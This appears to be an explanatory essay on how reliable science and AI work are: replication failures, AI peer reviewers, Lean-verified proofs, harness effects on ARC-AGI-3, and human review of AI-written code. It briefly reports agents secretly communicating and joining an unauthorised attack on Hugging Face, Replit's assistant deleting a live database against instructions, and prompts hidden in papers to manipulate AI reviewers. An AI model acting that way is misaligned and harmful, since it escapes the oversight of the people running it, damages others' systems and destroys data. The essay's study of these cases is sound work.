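Large replication projects get around this by retesting many findings at once. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The new data gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

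In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, reported its attempts to replicate 47 biomedical experiments. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average 60% larger than the new ones. Earlier projects had similar results. In a 2021 project on cancer biology, the typical effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original studies. In a 2015 project on 100 psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

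A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The replication itself may be wrong, or the second team may have studied different people or used slightly different materials. Suppose that replications succeed for 90% of true claims and, by luck, for 2.5% of false ones. If 55% of replications succeed, then 60% of the claims were true. But if the true effects are weaker than the first studies reported, replications might succeed for only 70% of true claims, and the same 55% would mean that 78% were true.

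The shrinking effects have a likely explanation that no referee could find by reading one paper. Suppose twenty teams study the same weak effect with small samples. A few will get a large result by chance, and journals prefer to publish those. Each paper may describe its experiment accurately, but the error comes from how journals choose which papers to publish. A journal could solve this problem by agreeing, before anyone knows the result, to publish a study, but a better referee could not.

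### How slowly corrections spread

Other scientists still have to learn that a replication has failed. Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology papers that the 2015 project had retested. Papers that failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations compared with papers that succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that later cited an original study also cited its replication. The research community evidently did not meet Longino's requirement that it respond to criticism in this case.

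Researchers may keep citing a paper even after a journal retracts it, though retraction should be a clearer signal because it comes from the journal. Hu, who works on research integrity for the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Over the next eleven years, more than 100 publications cited the trial approvingly, and almost none mentioned the retraction.

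Errors can also last when nobody has cheated. In 1865, the chemist Justus von Liebig marketed a meat extract on the theory that protein powers the muscles. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, measured the nitrogen they excreted, and found that fats and carbohydrates had supplied the energy, but Liebig's theory survived for decades.

Hu argues that science can correct itself only if corrections keep pace with new errors. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 false findings a year, and each year scientists correct 5% of those still standing. The stock of false findings grows until it reaches 20,000, when corrections match new errors. If the number of new errors doubles at the same correction rate, the stock eventually doubles too. Hu thinks something like this is happening, because companies that sell fake papers are growing quickly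 and AI models repeat what those papers claim. He gives no figure for the total stock of errors, and he helps to run two of the initiatives he recommends.

The claim that science corrects itself is therefore more plausible over the long run than in any particular year. Scientists did discover that many of their colleagues' findings fail to replicate, and they did eventually reject Liebig's theory. But a correction that arrives in eleven years is little help to a doctor who reads one new paper today, and she would do better to rely on a finding that several teams have repeated. The replication rates above describe single published claims, and the settled parts of a science could be far more reliable.

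### AI systems as reviewers

AI has made the shortage of reviewers worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe giving groups of AI agents a research topic and telling them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had written so much that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Journals assume that authors have checked their own work before a referee sees it, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this first check is missing here.

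AI models could supply some of the missing review. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 data-analysis projects from a graduate statistics course. The students had fitted models of partly hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five fellow students reviewed each project, and the instructor evaluated their comments and combined them with his own. Four AI agents with access to the code then reviewed the same projects. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but had different instructions.

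Each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the problems the human reviewers had raised, and most of the problems it raised were new. The agent with no special instructions was good at finding faults that show up only when someone reads or runs the code. For example, it found data loaded in reverse order and share prices analysed as if there were 365 trading days in a year instead of about 252. In some projects, the students had accidentally tested their model on simulated data instead of real data, and the program had run without an error message.

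The human reviewers raised 271 problems that all four agents missed:

| What the problem concerned | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 29% | The conclusion does not follow from the evidence |
| Meaning of the results | 28% | The data cannot determine a quantity, but the students blame their search method |
| Presentation | 22% | A graph has its time axis reversed |
| How to improve the model | 15% | Several epidemic waves call for a different model structure |
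| Knowledge of the subject | 6% | A dataset's definition of a "free and fair" election is open to dispute |

The agents looked for different problems depending on their instructions. An agent with a checklist criticized the students in about 13 of 16 projects from one term for not comparing their model with simpler ones, while the agent without a checklist never did. But the checklist did not significantly raise the share of human-reported problems that the agent found.

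The study doesn't give a detection rate for the agents or the human reviewers, because nobody knows how many problems the projects contained. Some problems that only the agents reported may be false alarms, since Lee and colleagues did not verify them all. The human reviewers were mostly students, and experienced referees might have caught more faults in the code. Still, the agents and humans reported so few of the same problems that a journal would probably learn more by adding an AI reviewer to a human one than by adding a second human.

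Replacing all the human reviewers with a panel of AI models is riskier. The four agents shared a model, so their shared blind spots aren't surprising. But models from different companies can share blind spots too, which is why the nine AI judges had only about two effective votes. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in response to the same scientific questions. They partly blame training models to give answers people like, which pulls the models towards familiar views. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, warn that groups of agents based on similar models may reach a false consensus, though they don't test this.

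If these arguments are right, an AI panel would be worst at questioning an assumption that nearly everyone in the literature shares, which is where a field most needs an outsider. Human referees in a small field also share teachers and assumptions, so either group could do better on a given paper. To settle this, researchers could plant errors in manuscripts and count how many are missed by every model in a mixed panel. Dishonest authors can also put prompts in their papers to manipulate AI reviewers, and a prompt that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that such prompts have turned up in published papers.

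The way AI reviewers work may matter as much as which models they use. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a proof in number theory that three AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. A tool from Liu's own group, running on an older model, then found one. In that tool, one agent flags possible errors and a second tries to confirm them. This is a single case, and the tool's makers chose it.

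### What a proof assistant verifies

Mathematics allows a stricter check than any reviewer can provide. In a proof assistant such as Lean, authors write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however plausible it looks. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or assume something extra as an axiom, but Lean can list these, so readers can see what a proof assumes.

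The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. In ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines 1/0 as 0 because this makes many proofs shorter. Someone who enters "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0" can therefore prove it in one line, by choosing x = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumed the usual meaning of division would draw a false conclusion from it.

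A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people can deal with this. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct on four grounds:

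- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had carefully vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, some of which outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first ground depends on judging what the words mean, and that required reading only a short statement. Alpöge did not write the statement for this proof, so he could not have tailored it to fit. Using several proof checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, and they are less likely to share a fault because different people wrote them in different languages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance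 by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

A formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that an ordinary written proof of it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof to translate into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Instead of translating the proof, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

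Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. The company published a written proof and a Lean version that differs from it. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, though they don't claim that proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

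### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems or groups of related problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

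OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on the same construction. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the 722 papers, but that figure reflects only errors found within a day.

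Outside mathematicians have settled very little since then. Liu's group ran its checking tool on 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects that most of the results are right or repairable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. This is an informed forecast, since nobody has checked all the results.

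One of the best-known results proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Mathematicians still hadn't verified it in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). A number theorist who welcomed the result because it simplified his own work said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searches 38 groups of results for useful new ideas but postpones the question of whether the results are valid.

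Some of the criticism also needs checking. In The Conversation's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the results, and it called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. Such a verdict is weak evidence unless it identifies a specific error that a person can confirm, because a model can reject a correct proof as easily as it can accept a false one. Lee also describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible, which makes the proof hard to check but doesn't show that it is wrong.

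The results with Lean proofs are safer if their formal statements are right. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they were. Famous problems may already have a vetted statement in Mathlib, as the Riemann hypothesis did. For an obscure problem, someone has to write a new statement, and if the model writes both the statement and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

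### Whose reliability a verified proof shows

Suppose a model's proofs are wrong nine times out of ten. The kernel catches every invalid proof and never spoils a valid one, so in the earlier formula d = 1 and f = 0, and the final error rate is zero whatever the model's own error rate. An author who is right half the time would have the same final error rate, but would need two attempts per proof on average instead of ten. A verified proof is therefore poor evidence that its author is reliable. Readers can trust it because the kernel checked it and people made sure that the theorem was stated correctly.

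The kernel doesn't detect errors in the formal statements, and these errors can be more common among verified proofs than among the problems as a whole. Suppose a model tries 100 hard problems and can prove one in ten. In two of the 100, the formal statement contains a loophole, like the one about division by zero, that makes it easy to prove. The model proves both of those and about ten of the others. Only 2% of the statements were faulty, but about 17% of the verified proofs are of faulty statements. This share rises as the problems get harder, because the model proves fewer of the correctly stated ones. People who vet formal statements should therefore check them again once a proof exists, especially if the proof is surprisingly short.

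The author still deserves credit for finding the proof, since the kernel can't suggest ideas and mathematicians had tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Finding a proof takes considerable ability, but that differs from reliability, since a mathematician can have brilliant ideas and still be wrong most of the time. It is unclear how much of the ability was Alpöge's. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

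To learn how reliable the model behind the 722 manuscripts is, mathematicians would need to see its failures as well. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Knowing how the company chose which results to formalise would also help. If it picked them at random and nearly all passed, the other 58% would probably be sound too. If it tried to formalise everything and the rest lack a Lean proof because the attempt failed, those results would deserve much less trust than the verified ones.

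## Testing an AI model alone or together with its checks

Even a full record of the failures of OpenAI's model would not describe the model alone. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and it retains nothing between requests. Other software has to send it the problem, pass along its earlier work and carry out its actions. A test score may therefore describe the model with very little software, the model in a full harness, or the model together with the people who review its work.

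### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares a player's performance, including how many actions they needed, with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With this harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote during a game. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. The adapter kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that Astra could still use its earlier work.

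The two scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize tested every setting in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

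The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort, so the harness's contribution varied with reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The software does not deserve all the credit. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored higher than that without either feature, though on a different set of games.

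People who ignore the harness can badly misjudge progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Which score describes the model itself depends on whether we count retained reasoning as the model's memory. A person playing these games remembers her plan from one move to the next, and Goldman counted memory as part of a believer's own process. If retained reasoning is Astra's memory, the Standard harness tests Astra without much of its memory. If it is a service provided by OpenAI's software, the adapter gives Astra outside help. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison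 between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who uses ChatGPT, because OpenAI uses the same features there.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own programs. For one maze game, the model wrote a route-finder and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

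### What average accuracy hides

Even when the harness stays the same, one average can conceal very different behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests. One was τ-bench, the customer-service test with 26 sound airline tasks, and the other was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They scored the agents on twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

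| Measure | Definition | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed | Low for all models |
| Consistency of action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run | Higher than for the order of actions |
| Consistency of action order | How few changes would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's | Lower than for the mix of actions |
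| Consistency of resource use | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary | Poor, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness to faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | High for most models |
| Robustness to the environment | Accuracy after changes in format, divided by normal accuracy | High for most models |
| Robustness to wording | Accuracy after rewording, divided by normal accuracy | Varies widely between models |
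| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | Much better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome | Better on τ-bench |
| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | Better in recent models |
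| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks with a violation | Most violations were mild or moderate |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months in which these models appeared. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. In an imaginary example, Agents A and B both have 60% accuracy on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 and always fails the other 40, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Agent A's outcome consistency is 1, and Agent B's is 0.04. If a company needs a task done correctly five times in a row, Agent A can do this for 60 of the tasks and Agent B for only about 8.

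Without a verifier, Agent A is better because its owner can learn which 40 tasks to give to someone else. But suppose a program can test every answer perfectly and let the agent try up to five times. Agent B, the inconsistent one, will then solve about 99 of the 100 tasks, since it fails all five attempts only 1% of the time, while Agent A will still solve 60.

Discrimination also matters more when people review the work. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong, and its owner has time to review 200. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 200 tasks with the lowest confidence will contain about 20 errors. If those 200 tasks instead contain 80 of the errors, the same reviewers will see four times as many errors. On τ-bench, most models' confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

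The robustness measures can mislead because they are ratios. An agent whose accuracy falls from 20% to 19% scores higher (0.95) than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% (0.90). Most people would still prefer the second agent.

### Which measures could describe a model alone

Researchers could measure outcome consistency, robustness to wording, calibration, discrimination and the Brier score for a model without tools, using only questions it can answer in text. But even then, the model's surroundings can affect the results. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes deliberate randomness. Answers can still vary because of tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how many other requests the server is handling.

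The remaining measures depend much more on the setting. A model without tools has no sequence of actions to compare. If a harness repeats a failed search before the model receives an error message, the model will seem more robust to faults. An agent without permission to issue refunds can't issue a wrong one, and deleting a file does little harm if someone can restore it in a minute. Since Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each test, they warn that other harnesses could give very different results.

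### Comparing AI with professionals

A person's score also depends on what help she may use. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, who worked without a scratch pad or a code interpreter. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

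ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI model with a score of 60% could therefore do better than most individuals and still fail games that some people can solve. Since the testers were not specialists, the results provide little evidence about how Astra compares with professionals.

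The persuasion experiment tested AI models against individual experts. The models beat the coached debaters only when the models could write faster and at greater length than a person.

Other studies compared AI with human work that had already been checked. The AI agents that reviewed statistics projects each raised only about a third of the problems in the human reviews, but each human review combined the work of several students and their instructor. An agent could miss two-thirds of these problems and still find more than any one student did.

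The MASAI breast-screening trial compared two complete screening arrangements, both of which included radiologists. Its results help a health service choose between the arrangements, but they don't show whether the AI program is better than a radiologist.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model errs on 8% of cases and an expert on 10%. The model is more accurate if both work alone. If a colleague catches 60% of the expert's errors, her reviewed work has an error rate of 4%, half the model's. If her institution has a further check that catches half of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 2%.

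A fairer comparison would have the same colleague check the model's work. If he catches 60% of its errors too, its final error rate is 3.2%, which is again better than the human's. But if its mistakes are harder to spot and he catches only 40%, the rate is 4.8%, which is worse. Researchers therefore have to measure how well people detect the model's errors, rather than assume that a check designed for human work will be equally effective.

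### Tasks that succeed with human help

People may also help during the work, which makes success harder to attribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analysed how the company's own researchers used AI agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

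Suppose that agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks. If more than half of those successes involved an intervention, the agents succeeded without help on fewer than 40% of the tasks. That share might have been higher if nobody had intervened, since a researcher may step in just because she has changed her mind. To learn how many tasks would have failed without help, researchers would have to leave some agents alone and compare the results.

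The figures are also limited because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Nor does the number of interventions measure how closely people checked the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a researcher may intervene because she has understood the code, or only because the program failed to run.

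### Can reviewers keep up with AI-written code?

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

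The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People left about 11 of the original 100 unreviewed, and about 99 of the later 310. They commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but the total grew faster.

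He and colleagues looked for signs that more errors were escaping. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the AI tools may have made fewer mistakes. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works today may be hard to maintain later.

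The company had unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may not see the same increase in output. But automated review is now common elsewhere. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of developers had no experience of it. Interviews suggested that developers may adopt AI review because they have so many pull requests. Most developers (89%) checked whether the AI reviewers' comments were valid.

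Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects were also writing fewer comments per line of code, and worry that people will approve work they don't understand. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. If this happens widely, reviewers will have more code to review and catch a smaller share of its errors.

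Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing the people responsible for AI-written work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask them to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop development and any release that relied on the research until they could. Such an audit would show whether people understood the work, but not how many errors they would find in it. To measure that, a company could plant errors, much as the *BMJ* did with its reviewers. Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage.

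### Institutions for AI agents

If people can't review everything, AI agents will have to check one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that researchers should study the rules under which agents work together, as well as the agents themselves. He begins with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They shared discoveries and divided up tasks, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing one agent on its own would probably not have predicted this.

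Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions. Participants should contribute to the work they benefit from. Those in authority should have to answer for their decisions. Institutions should separate tasks that need different standards, preserve independent opinions, and reward people or agents who find errors. Humans should set the goals and revise rules that fail.

Törnberg applies these principles to scientific publishing. Human researchers review papers partly from a sense of duty, and writing a paper takes so long that reviewers have some chance of keeping up. AI agents have no such duty and can produce papers very quickly. He suggests that the agents' operators should earn credits for good reviews and spend them to submit papers. He also wants reviewers to judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important, so that small but correct results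 can enter the record.

Törnberg himself warns that arrangements that work for people may not work for AI agents. A scientist who writes dishonest reviews can lose her reputation, but someone can replace a discredited agent with a copy under a new name. He would therefore hold the person or organisation operating an agent responsible, and record which model produced each contribution. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so ten approvals could provide little more evidence than one. Törnberg recommends reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, who record their opinions before reading anyone else's. This should help only partly, since models from different companies also share errors.

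Credits for reviews may encourage careless reviewing or lead operators to agree to approve one another's papers. Giving editors more power when they agree with past decisions may make a journal more uniform without making it more accurate.

The ease of copying agents also makes it easier to study the effects of rules. When two human institutions get different results, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the people made the difference. With AI agents, researchers could give each group the same models, tasks and computing power, and change only the rules. Suppose two groups review papers with planted errors, and one finds 30% of the errors while the other finds 60%. If the difference persists over many trials, the rules must have caused it. Such an experiment would measure an institution's contribution much more directly than most studies of people can.

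Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for AI agents that follows several of these principles. He presents it to illustrate how such experiments might work, so it is not yet evidence that the principles make AI research more reliable.

### When checks are slow, costly or absent

The argument for judging a model together with its checks assumes that the checks happen. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when an agent runs unattended, nothing catches its mistakes before they have consequences. In that case, the model's own error rate matters most.

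Often people check only some of the work. Let c be the share of answers that anyone checks. If the check spoils no right answers and reviewers choose cases without regard to whether they are wrong,

final error = e(1 − cd)

Suppose the producer errs on 10% of cases and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the work they check. If they check 89% of the work, the final error rate is 2.9%. If they check only 68%, as the software company eventually did, it rises to 4.6%. To bring it back to 2.9%, the producer would have to reduce its own error rate from 10% to about 6.3%. If output also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the producer's error rate would have to fall to about 2% to keep the number of undetected errors the same. The example leaves out automated review, which could catch many of the errors that people no longer look for.

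Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A model that made fewer mistakes would leave them less to correct, but they could safely check less only if they had good evidence that it was more reliable.

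Some checks come too late to prevent the harm. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages, but only because he sued. Anyone who received the same wrong advice and did not complain would have lost the money.

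Other mistakes are hard to reverse. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A reviewer can find the error in the record afterwards, but she can't undo it without a backup. The company could have required a person's approval before the assistant ran such a command. Without that check, the safety of the data depended on the assistant getting it right the first time.
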